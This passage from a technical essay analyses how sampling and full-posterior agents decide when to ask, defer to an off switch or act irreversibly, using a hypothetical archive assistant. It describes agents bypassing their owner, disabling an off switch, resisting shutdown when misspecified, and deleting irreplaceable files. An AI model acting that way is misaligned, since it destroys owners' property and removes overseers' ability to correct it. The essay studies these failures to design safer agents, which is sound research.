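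The identity behind the regret bounds still holds without that feedback, but the disappointment on its right-hand side never shrinks because the agent never observes it. In the archive example, an assistant that knew the owner's values would earn 9.7 on average. The sampling agent earns −4.61, so its regret is about 14.3 per archive, while the full-posterior agent's is 2.1. If the owner stays silent, regret grows in proportion to the number of archives instead of its square root, reaching 143 for the sampling agent and 21 for the full-posterior agent after ten archives.

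The bound on mistakes still holds in a sense when nobody learns anything, because the one-line argument applies separately to each round and doesn't need independent actions. The sampling agent then averages 5.4 mistakes in ten archives, against 4 for the plurality rule, and neither rate improves over time.

The effect of the holding period also depends on whether the owner gives feedback. With feedback, successive draws lead to nearly the same behaviour as the evidence accumulates. If the owner is silent, each new draw has a 54% chance of differing from the last, however long the assistant has been at work. If the assistant keeps one draw for all ten archives, it behaves consistently, and its chance of destroying any irreplaceable drafts is 6% instead of nearly 10%. But if it does destroy them, it does so in all ten archives, and the expected number of ruined archives is 0.6 either way.

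A designer could supply the missing signal by treating the owner's approval as the reward. The theorems would then apply to approval, which is not the same as what the owner values. An owner who hasn't yet noticed that the drafts are gone may well approve of the tidy folder. The agent could instead ask the owner before it acts, if its decision rule gives it a reason to.

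## Theorems on asking people and accepting correction

Suppose the archive assistant can ask the owner one question before it acts. The interruption reduces the payoff by 1, and the owner answers truthfully. Asking then has the same payoffs as waiting a day in the earlier version of the example: 9 under A, 9 under B and 6 under C. Its expected value is 8.7, against 7.6 for compressing at once. A full-posterior agent that plans ahead therefore asks, and it would do so as long as the interruption reduced the payoff by less than 2.1.

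### Why a sampling agent doesn't ask

Asking isn't the best action under any of the three hypotheses. If the owner wants space, deleting earns 10 and asking first earns 9. Sorting beats asking by the same margin under B, as does compressing under C. An agent that treats its sampled hypothesis as true has no use for the owner's answer, so it wouldn't ask even if asking lowered its reward by only 0.01. A mean-reward agent doesn't ask either, but it compresses, so on average it earns only 1.1 less than an agent that asks, while the sampling agent earns 13.3 less.

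This result depends on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. If the designer merges A and C as before, asking is worth 8.6 under the merged hypothesis, and the next best action, compressing, is worth 7.9. The sampling agent then asks with probability 0.7. It will give up some value to resolve uncertainty within a hypothesis, but never to find out which hypothesis is true, so if each hypothesis is one account of what the owner values, the agent will never give up value to find out what the owner values.

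In one variant of the suitcase lock from the discussion of *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, passing earns 9 whether or not the combination is right. Passing still tests a combination, so it is as informative as guessing. The sampling agent guesses anyway, because a guess would earn 10 if the combination it has drawn were right. With a million combinations, it makes about half a million wrong guesses, each of which earns 1 instead of 9. It therefore loses about four million in total to gain 1 on the correct guess. Garrabrant granted that one could combine averaging and maximising in other ways, and defended sampling for its long-run guarantees.

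Russo and colleagues give a similar example in their tutorial. One of $k$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. Another action gives a reward of at most ½, but the exact amount identifies which of the $k$ actions gives 1. Trying that action once is enough to find the best one, yet Thompson sampling never takes it and tests the $k$ candidates one by one.

### A bandit with hidden preferences

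Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, turned this failure into a theorem. Their "bandit alignment problem" resembles the repeated choices of the previous section, except that the agent never sees its reward from acting. It has $N$ options, called arms. Pulling arm $a$ produces an outcome of 1 with unknown probability $\phi_a$, and otherwise 0. A person likes a 1 from that arm to an unknown degree $\theta_a$ between 0 and 1, and likes a 0 to the degree $1-\theta_a$. The expected reward is

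$$\phi_a\theta_a+(1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a),$$

which is high when the arm tends to produce what the person likes. Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can ask about it. A question has a reward of −1, and the person says yes with probability $\theta_a$. At the start, the agent considers every value of $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ equally likely.

Pulling an arm never earns less than 0, so the probability that asking a question is the best action is 0. A Thompson sampling agent therefore never asks, and it keeps learning what each arm produces without ever learning whether the person likes it.

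Jeon and Van Roy conclude that this agent pulls arms uniformly at random forever. That is exactly true before the first pull, or if there are only two arms. With three or more, the agent comes to favour arms with predictable outcomes, because their rewards could be very high (or very low). This preference doesn't help, because without answers every arm has an expected reward of ½. With sixteen arms, the best one has an expected reward of about 0.80 on average, so the agent loses about 0.30 per step and its regret is linear (it grows in proportion to time). A mean-reward agent does exactly as badly, because it expects ½ from any arm and −1 from a question, so it never asks.

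Jeon and Van Roy prove that if an agent gathers information first and maximises expected reward afterwards, its regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions plus the number of steps. They see this pattern in current practice, where companies collect human feedback in a training phase and then deploy the model. However long the first phase lasts, the agent may finish it preferring the wrong action, and it never checks after that. The second phase is a mean-reward agent, so the theorem also counts against the simplest full-posterior rule. Asking at a fixed rate forever also gives linear regret, because the agent keeps losing reward by asking questions whose answers it no longer needs.

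### Choosing actions for what they reveal

Russo and Van Roy had proposed a rule that avoids both errors in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). At each step the agent chooses probabilities for its actions, written $\pi$, that minimise the information ratio

$$\Gamma_t(\pi)=\frac{\big(\text{expected regret of this step}\big)^2}{\text{expected information gained from this step}}.$$

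In Jeon and Van Roy's version, the denominator is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ and $\phi$. An action that loses reward can still have a low ratio if it is informative enough. The best $\pi$ never needs to mix more than two actions.

In the archive with a silent owner, deleting, compressing and sorting reveal nothing, while a question removes all the uncertainty. If the penalty for asking is 1, information-directed sampling always asks. If the penalty is 5, it still asks 72% of the time and otherwise compresses, although the answer is worth only 2.1 for a single archive. The rule doesn't account for how many remaining decisions could use the answer. Asking is worth a penalty of 5 if there are three or more archives to tidy for the same owner, but for one archive it's a mistake that a full-posterior agent wouldn't make.

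Jeon and Van Roy prove that the regret of this rule over $T$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;\,|\mathcal A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ counts questions as well as arms. Regret per step therefore shrinks to zero. The bound is very loose, though. With sixteen arms and sixteen questions, it only drops below the sampling agent's loss of 0.30 per step after about four trillion steps.

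The rule did far better than that in simulation. Jeon and Van Roy ran it on ten random problems with sixteen arms and compared it with two agents that explored first, one for 3,200 steps and the other for 16,000. Those agents tried each arm and each question 100 and 500 times respectively, but still failed to identify the best arm in a significant number of cases. Their regret grew linearly during exploration and afterwards. The regret of information-directed sampling eventually grew roughly like $\sqrt T$, the rate that Thompson sampling achieves in ordinary bandits.

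### Letting the owner say no

An owner can correct an assistant by stopping it, even if the assistant doesn't ask first. The standard models of this are assistance games, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes them as games in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but the robot doesn't know the reward function at first and must learn it from what the person does. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Fern and colleagues introduced these games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so independently in 2016.

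Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the smallest interesting case. A robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount $U$ to a person. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets an action worth $U$ go ahead, the gain from deferring is

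$$\Delta=\mathbb E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb E[U],\,0\}.$$

A person who always judges correctly allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive. Deferring then keeps all the possible gains and avoids all the possible losses, so $\Delta$ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could have either sign. Suppose the archive assistant's only options are to delete the old material or leave it alone:

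| Choice | A (0.6) | B (0.3) | C (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without permission | 10 | 6 | −200 | −12.2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose deletion and wait | 10 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 |

A full-posterior agent waits for the same reason it would ask a question, though it learns less from a veto than from a full answer. The benefit also depends on the veto being a response to $U$. If the off switch tripped at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it could never exceed the larger of the two.

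A sampling agent never expects more from waiting than from the best other choice under the hypothesis it has drawn. If it draws A, it expects 10 from deleting and 10 from waiting. A designer could tell it to wait whenever there's a tie, and with a perfect owner it would then do as well as the full-posterior agent. But the tie disappears if the owner makes mistakes. With $\alpha=0.2$ in the earlier model of human choice, the owner vetoes a deletion worth 10 about 12% of the time. Under A, waiting is then worth only 8.8, so the agent deletes without permission, and it does the same under B. It bypasses the owner with probability 0.9 and has a 9% chance of destroying irreplaceable drafts. The full-posterior agent still waits, for an expected 6.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring is optimal for an agent certain of one reward function only if the person is perfectly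 rational.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that five summary statistics determine what the robot does.

### When a full-posterior agent stops deferring

The agent has less incentive to defer as it learns more about $U$. Suppose its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 10, and the owner judges perfectly. Deferring adds 0.83 to the expected value if the standard deviation is 10, 0.04 if it is 5, and about a ten-millionth if it is 2. In the last case, even a very small loss from waiting outweighs the gain.

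This is right if the agent's beliefs are sound, since a well-informed assistant shouldn't keep interrupting. But a bad assumption can also make an agent confident. With the archive posterior from $\alpha=5$, the owner's permission to delete is worth only 0.006 to the agent, although nobody has established that the drafts are replaceable.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Exaggerated uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also warn that the person's veto is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, use those sources to learn what it needs, and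 then decide for itself.

Misspecification is a more serious objection, because it can remove the incentive. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$. The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it takes it whatever the person says. In half of those cases the true result is −50. This lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5, and since no outcome is better than 2, the person loses on average under any strategy. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the order to shut down as evidence about $\theta$ but prefers to carry on under either value.

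Neither averaging over hypotheses nor sampling one can correct an error that all the hypotheses share. The theorems on deference and the convergence theorems for sampling both assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, but being able to shut an agent down matters most when an assumption like this is false.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) measured a milder version of the problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their setup, a person who sometimes errs gives orders, and the robot infers a reward function from them and decides whether to comply. With a correct model, a robot that acts on the average reward function never does worse in expectation than one that obeys every order. When the robot's model left out features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant extra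 features, the robot obeyed more and still outperformed a blindly obedient one. They therefore advise designers to include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

One of their results favours acting on a single hypothesis. A robot that uses the reward function that best fits the orders so far will follow a person's first order if any robot of this type would. Unlike the robot that uses the average, it also behaves the same however reliable it assumes the person to be. However, it picks the best-fitting hypothesis instead of drawing one at random.

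A sampling agent can even be unable to follow a sensible order. In the version of the archive example where sorting is worth 8 under C, compressing isn't the best action under any hypothesis, so a sampling agent never chooses it. If the owner orders it to compress, it updates its posterior, draws a hypothesis again and does something else. The full-posterior agent complies because compressing still has the highest expected value after the update. With $\alpha=1$, the updated probabilities are about 0.63, 0.12 and 0.24.

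People also make mistakes when they answer questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and conclude that it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. Much lower error rates can matter too. If the archive's owner names the right hypothesis 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the value of an answer falls from 2.1 to 0.74, which is less than the 1 subtracted for asking. The full-posterior agent then compresses instead of asking, which is safe under every hypothesis, but a sampling agent doesn't have this fallback.

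An owner may also veto an action because the owner and the agent know different facts, rather than because of the owner's values. Garber and colleagues show that this can undermine the original guarantee.

### People who can't say which they prefer

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) rebuilds the off-switch game around a robot that learns from a person's stated preferences. The three had proved the first results in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). If the person sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of the person's utility never finds it best to defer. If communication carries a penalty, such a robot never defers, even to a perfectly rational person.

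They checked this in 1,000 simulations, each giving the robot 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred. Three robots with different approximations of the full posterior all deferred in some runs, and the differences between them were fairly small. The result should also apply to sampling agents, because the proof depends only on the robot acting as if one utility function were certain. It applies equally to a mean-reward agent. A full-posterior agent gets the benefit only if it keeps track of its uncertainty while deciding whether to defer.

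In their argument about incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues consider people who care about several things but have no fixed exchange rate between them. Suppose the archive's owner values both space and order, and compressing scores 8 for space and 7 for order, while sorting scores 5 and 10. Compressing is better if space gets more than half the weight, and sorting is better if it gets less. An owner forced to choose may settle on a slightly different weight each time, and so pick compressing on Monday and sorting on Tuesday. They model this as a random draw of the weight, which makes the owner something like a sampling agent. A robot that looks for one utility function will conclude that the owner chooses carelessly. If it is also certain of that function, it will stop deferring to the owner, even though the owner has made no mistake.

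They blame the way companies collect preference data, usually by requiring annotators to pick one of two answers. They propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. If the person is rational, no alternative is then better than deferring under every one of those functions. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, and the robot takes no action when none of its options dominates.

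*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that if some human values are incommensurable, there is no true utility function for an assistance game to find. An agent that is uncertain only about which function a person has doesn't allow for the possibility that they have none. Learning several functions partly answers this objection, but it still assumes that each value can be put on a numerical scale and that the agent knows how many values there are.

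### Adding a separate rule for when to ask

To bound the regret of information-directed sampling, Jeon and Van Roy analyse an agent that may repair sampling. It draws an arm as Thompson sampling would, then asks about that arm with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise pulls it. For long runs they set $\varepsilon=\sqrt{|\mathcal A|/T}$, which is about 1.3% with sixteen arms and 100,000 steps, or about 1,300 questions. They use this agent only in the proof, but their general regret bound applies to any agent and their estimates hold after any history. The repaired sampler therefore seems to have the same guarantee as information-directed sampling, with regret per step going to zero.

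That fixes the long-run average but barely reduces the risk to the first archive. An assistant that asks 1.8% of the time acts on its sampled hypothesis the other 98.2%, so its chance of destroying irreplaceable drafts falls only from 6% to 5.9%.

A more responsive rule would draw two hypotheses and ask a person when they recommend different actions. In the archive, they differ 54% of the time. The risk falls to 3.6%, which is the chance that C is true and both draws are A, and the expected value rises from −4.61 to about 0.97. Ten draws would reduce the risk to 0.06%. But this rule still ignores the size of the payoffs, so the agent would rarely ask about an improbable catastrophe, however bad it is.

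The agent could instead calculate how much an answer would gain and ask whenever that exceeds what asking would lose. It would then earn the full 8.7 in the archive, but the calculation requires the expected value of every action over the whole posterior. Once the agent has those values and has decided against asking, it's hard to see why it should draw a hypothesis at random instead of taking the action with the highest expected value.

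Other proposals make the agent accept correction regardless of its posterior. Milli and colleagues have their robot obey its first ten orders while checking whether its model, fitted to each order alone, would have led it to obey. If the model fails this test too often, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the safeguard when its model lacked features, and equally well when the model had them all.

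Carey proposes a small, separately verified module that shuts the robot down on command. In the game with the sign error, the module restores a positive expected value of 0.9. The module fails if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the module works and gains even slightly by avoiding it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a correctly programmed robot would then switch itself off too.

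Benavoli and colleagues rank obedience to a shutdown command strictly above the task, so the agent compares options by their task value only if they are equally obedient. A fixed bonus for obedience wouldn't be enough, because if each archive is worth up to 10, a bonus of 50 outweighs one archive but not six. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities can guarantee that an agent accepts correction. One part of its design penalises any first move that permanently removes future options, so under every hypothesis it would count against deleting the archive.

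Rules like these could govern a sampling agent as easily as a full-posterior agent. But most of them take effect only when someone gives an order, and the archive's owner can't object to a deletion that nobody has mentioned. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, on the grounds that an agent about to do something catastrophic should perhaps encourage people to stop it. A full-posterior assistant that gives C a probability of 0.1 has a reason to give such a warning, while one that has sampled A and acts as if A were certain does not.

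## Theorems on irreversible harm

A sampling agent learns from its mistakes, so the guarantees for sampling either assume that it can recover from them or cover only its performance afterwards. For example, an archive assistant that deletes the only copy of a manuscript may do better with the next archive, but the manuscript is still lost.

### Traps and recoverability

A trap is a state from which an agent can't recover the value it has lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. The agent starts in a state where action $a$ earns 1 per round. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a state where every action earns 0 forever. In a second possible world, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in must still choose in the first round, and that choice determines whether it loses nothing or about 1,000 over 1,000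 rounds. Whatever rule it uses, its expected regret in at least one of the two worlds is at least half the number of rounds, so regret grows linearly. If the worlds are equally likely, a sampling agent and a full-posterior agent both end up in the trap half the time.

Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and either resetting the agent after each one or taking its earlier behaviour as given when measuring its regret in the current one. If earlier behaviour is taken as given, an agent that does irreversible harm in its first episode can still have zero regret in every later one. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret across a sufficiently general set of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

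Leike and colleagues bound the regret of Thompson sampling by assuming recoverability. Let $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ be the best value still attainable after the history $h_t$. The environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big|\to 0 ,$$

where the superscript is the policy the agent followed up to time $t$. An agent that has behaved as badly as possible must therefore be able to switch to the best policy $\pi^*$ and do almost as well from then on as one that followed it all along. Under this assumption, and some conditions on discounting, the sampling agent's average loss per step goes to zero.

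The assumption is stronger than it looks, because it can fail even when the agent can always return to a good state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a bad policy can leave the agent ten steps away from the only state that gives any reward. Having to walk back reduces the best attainable value by 65%, since $0.9^{10}$ is 0.35, and the loss is just as large after a million steps as after a hundred. The assumption would hold if the effective horizon kept growing, because ten steps would then become a negligible part of it. If hypothesis C is true and the owner never stops missing the drafts, the archive violates the assumption under any discounting.

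### An agent that tries everything

An agent's regret permanently includes its early mistakes. Asymptotic optimality only requires the agent to end up doing as well as it still can, but Cohen and colleagues showed that even this standard is dangerous. Their proof starts from a "try everything" lemma. If a situation keeps coming up and a program could recognise it, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out each computable plan of finite length from that situation infinitely often.

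To see why, suppose an agent presses a button nine times to no benefit and never presses it again. One computable environment matches the real world exactly until the tenth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same evidence in both, so it would behave the same way. In the second it would miss the maximum reward forever, so it can't be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works after any finite number of presses. Cohen and colleagues extend it to longer plans by induction on plan length.

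The destruction theorem follows quickly. Suppose some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and opportunities to carry it out keep coming up. The agent survives $n$ separate attempts with probability at most $0.99^n$, which is below 1% after 500 attempts and goes to zero as $n$ grows. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually stops getting such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world would always have some way to destroy itself. The same proof applies to any other event, including the loss of everything an owner cares about.

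The theorem's two main assumptions are that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches the maximum. Without the second, an agent already earning nearly the maximum would have no reason to press the button. Cohen and colleagues say the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without the second assumption.

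They prove a slightly weaker theorem for agents whose average shortfall over time goes to zero, and apply it to Thompson sampling. As the convergence results showed, their source doesn't establish that Thompson sampling belongs to this group. But a direct argument seems to work, at least for a trap that a single action can trigger. The hypothesis that the tenth press brings reward forever fits everything the agent has seen exactly as well as the true hypothesis does, so the evidence never changes the odds between them. Since the true hypothesis keeps some probability, this one does too. An agent that keeps sampling hypotheses will eventually sample this one while the button is in reach, and press it. If nothing happens, the same argument applies to the hypothesis about the eleventh press.

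The argument puts no limit on how long the agent will take to draw the hypothesis about the tenth press. If the truth is a billion times as probable as that hypothesis, the agent will need at least a billion draws on average. A short list of hypotheses might not include one like it. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast for any particular agent, but a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal. Leike likewise concludes, in a form suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that an agent can't be asymptotically optimal if it avoids every trap.

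A Bayes-optimal agent can choose never to try something dangerous that it thinks is unlikely to work, and Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable given their destruction theorem. One of the three researchers made the same choice as a child, when he wondered whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. The agent's tendency to stop exploring looked like a defect when nothing could go badly wrong, but it can keep the agent from being destroyed when there are traps.

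### When only the values are uncertain

These theorems concern agents that don't know what will happen when they act. The archive assistant knows exactly what deletion does and is unsure only whether the owner will mind. The "try everything" lemma doesn't carry over to this case. A sampling agent takes only actions that are best under some value hypothesis, so it never deletes unless deletion is best under at least one.

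Here too, a hypothesis survives when no evidence counts against it. If the owner stays silent, the assistant gets no evidence against A and keeps sampling it. If the owner complains at once, the assistant can learn to stop, but only after the first loss.

An agent that is unsure only of values has one advantage over the agent in Kosoy's example, where no rule can do better than guess which action leads to the trap. The assistant knows in advance that deletion is irreversible and compression isn't, even though it doesn't know whether an empty folder is a trap (under C) or the goal (under A). So it can avoid irreversible actions without first working out what the owner wants.

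A designer can also remove the trap. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for a month and the owner checks the archive every week, the owner can reverse a mistaken deletion, and the theorems on learning from mistakes become relevant again. Cohen and colleagues compare this with raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which risks are too dangerous to test.

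### Fresh draws and many copies

Suppose the assistant tidies one large archive in five batches and gets no reaction between them. If C is true, every batch contains irreplaceable drafts. Keeping one draw throughout leaves the risk at 6%. With a fresh draw for each batch, the assistant spares all the drafts only if it never draws A, so the risk rises to

$$0.1\times(1-0.4^5)=9.9\%.$$

With fresh draws, the risk reaches 8.4% after two batches. As with the silent owner's ten archives, redrawing doesn't change the expected number of losses, so its harm depends on how the losses combine. If the five batches are chapters of a book that is worthless with any chapter missing, redrawing raises the expected damage by about two thirds. If they are copies of the same book, the owner loses it only when the assistant deletes all five. The probability of that is 6% with one kept draw but only $0.1\times0.6^5$,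 or about 0.8%, with fresh draws. Catastrophes are probably more like the missing chapter, because a single bad decision is often enough to cause one.

Similar arithmetic applies to many copies of an agent working at the same time. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a copy with the same posterior, and 100 of them have irreplaceable drafts. If each copy makes its own draw, about 60 of those 100 owners lose their drafts, and the number will almost certainly be between 45 and 75. If the copies instead share one draw, perhaps because the developer fixed one random seed for all of them, the average is still 60, but there is a 60% chance that all 100 owners lose their drafts and a 40% chance that none of them does.

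A society can usually absorb scattered losses more easily than simultaneous ones, which favours separate draws. But a shared draw is easier to test, because a trial with a few owners shows what every other copy will do.

Copies of a full-posterior agent with the same posterior also act alike. In the archive they all compress, which harms nobody. But if the posterior is badly wrong, they all make the same mistake.

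### An improbable or missing hypothesis

The full-posterior agent protects the drafts only if the probability of C is above 1 in 208. If that probability is 0.4% and A is still twice as likely as B, deleting has an expected value of 7.83 and compressing has 7.66, so the agent deletes and takes the full 0.4% risk of destroying irreplaceable drafts. The sampling agent deletes only when it draws A, which has a probability of 0.664, so its risk is 0.004 × 0.664, or about 0.27%.

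If 0.4% is the right probability, deletion is the better choice on average, at least for someone willing to accept a small chance of a large loss in exchange for many small gains. By its own estimate, the full-posterior agent never runs a risk above 1 in 208 here, because it stops deleting when the risk reaches that level. The sampling agent's risk keeps rising with the probability of C and peaks at 17%, when that probability is 50%.

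The full-posterior agent does much worse if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the designer never thought of C, so the agent gives A two thirds of the probability and B one third. The full-posterior agent then always deletes, while the sampling agent deletes two times in three. The table gives the chance of destroying irreplaceable drafts in each case.

| Probability the agent gives C | Full-posterior agent | Sampling agent, one draw | Sampling agent, five fresh draws |
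|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 6% | 9.9% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.27% | 0.40% |
| None, although C is true | 100% | 67% | 99.6% |

The sampling agent is safer in the last two rows only if it makes few draws. Its advantage comes from sometimes drawing B and sorting the files, which happens to be harmless, and not from noticing danger. An agent that did nothing one time in three would get the same protection.

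### Poor results and catastrophes

You can't tell from regret alone where harm begins. In the original archive, an assistant with a regret of 8 would earn 1.7 of the possible 9.7, which leaves the owner better off than with no assistant. The sampling agent, with a regret of 14.3, earns −4.6 and leaves the owner worse off. Distance from the worst possible result isn't a much better measure of harm, because that result is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, and the usual worry is about an agent that does damage while pursuing something else.

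Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^\perp$ is what they could expect if the state of the world had nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, it is the value of a sequence of states that is independent of the true reward function and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program can describe. An agent's expected performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

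$$V\le \eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset .$$

The number $\eta$ measures how much of the existing benefit the agent undoes. A robot that knocks over a vase does only slightly worse than the baseline, so its performance counts as catastrophic only for a tiny $\eta$. At $\eta=1$, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a player who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A very short program could fill a billion cells with blocks chosen at random from 440 kinds. The result would almost certainly contain no city, but it would also contain none of the giant spider-shaped buildings that this player detests, so it is far better than the worst case. In a smaller grid where they could calculate both values, the baseline was about 7.8 and the orthogonal value was 0. About 4.1 of the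 baseline came from the good state people had already reached, and 3.7 came from what they would go on to do.

Suppose that leaving the archive alone is worth 0 and replacing its contents with random data is worth −100 on average. The full-posterior agent earns 7.6, so its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree. The sampling agent earns −4.61, which is catastrophic for $\eta$ up to about 0.05, and the plurality rule earns −12.2, which is catastrophic for $\eta$ up to 0.12. By this measure, both do harm, but neither comes close to destroying everything of value in the archive.

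These figures are averages, so a good one doesn't rule out a disaster for some owners. When C has a probability of 0.4%, the full-posterior agent earns 7.83, well above the baseline, although one owner in 250 loses 200. The definition is therefore a measure of an agent's design rather than of what happens to a particular owner. Marklund and colleagues average over the designer's uncertainty instead of the agent's, which seems right, since an agent shouldn't score better because it is overconfident. If the designer gives C a probability of 0.1 but builds an agent that ignores C, the full-posterior agent scores −12.2 and the sampling agent about −6, both below the baseline.

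### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues follow their destruction theorem with an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It acts on its full posterior most of the time, but to explore, it hands control to a mentor, either a person or a program that people already trust. Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor acted for one step, two steps and so on. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control.

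Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and it may get more because it can combine what it has learned in ways the mentor never tried. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert or to recognise danger, as long as the mentor's own actions avoid it.

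Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and about a fifth held traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over twenty runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor. It also outperformed a Thompson sampling agent and two other asymptotically optimal agents, all three of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of its steps. The comparison doesn't include a full-posterior agent without a mentor, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the mentor and how much from not exploring recklessly.

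Mentee's guarantee is also limited. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues state that it can still enter a trap it has misjudged while acting on its own beliefs. In the archive example, a Mentee that did not know of C would delete just as the full-posterior agent does.

Kosoy's algorithm adds an adviser to a sampling agent. The agent draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it for a fixed period. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis whose probability is still above some cutoff. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent lets the adviser choose instead. In the archive, an agent that has drawn A wants to delete, but under C the owner never would, so the agent hands the decision to the owner. If it has drawn B, it sorts without asking. The random draw therefore can't cause an irreversible loss while C is above the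 cutoff. The agent also stops following its drawn hypothesis once that hypothesis falls below the cutoff, even if the period hasn't ended.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for environments that may contain traps, without dividing time into episodes. The bound grows like the ¾ power of the agent's horizon, while the number of handovers to the adviser grows like its fourth root, so a horizon 16 times as long needs about twice as many handovers. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and takes one of the best long-term actions with at least some minimum probability. The constants in the bound are large. With three hypotheses, three actions and an adviser who takes a best action just over a tenth of the time, the bound falls below the total available reward only for horizons beyond roughly 10,000 steps, even if one ignores a further unspecified constant.

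The theorem also assumes a known reward function. Kosoy's hypotheses are about the world and the adviser, so the theorem supports using this rule for uncertain values only by analogy. The cutoff also recreates a form of the full-posterior agent's weakness. With a cutoff of 1%, an agent that gives C a probability of 0.4% discards C and deletes without asking whenever it draws A.

### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

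Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the average with a worst case. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the posterior. If $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent follows

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu .$$

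With $\beta=0.95$, the archive assistant keeps all three hypotheses. The worst result is −200 for deleting, 7 for compressing and 5 for sorting, so it compresses. With $\beta=0.5$, it keeps only hypothesis A and deletes.

Under this rule, the agent compresses even in the two cases where the full-posterior agent fails. A 95% pessimist considers only A and B if C has a probability of 0.4%, and the same two remain if the designer never thought of C. The worst result of deleting is then 6, still below the 7 for compressing. This is partly luck, because the agent would delete in both cases if deleting were worth 7.5 under B instead of 6. Raising $\beta$ to 0.996 would bring C back into the set in the first case, but no value of $\beta$ would do so in the second, because C was never on the list.

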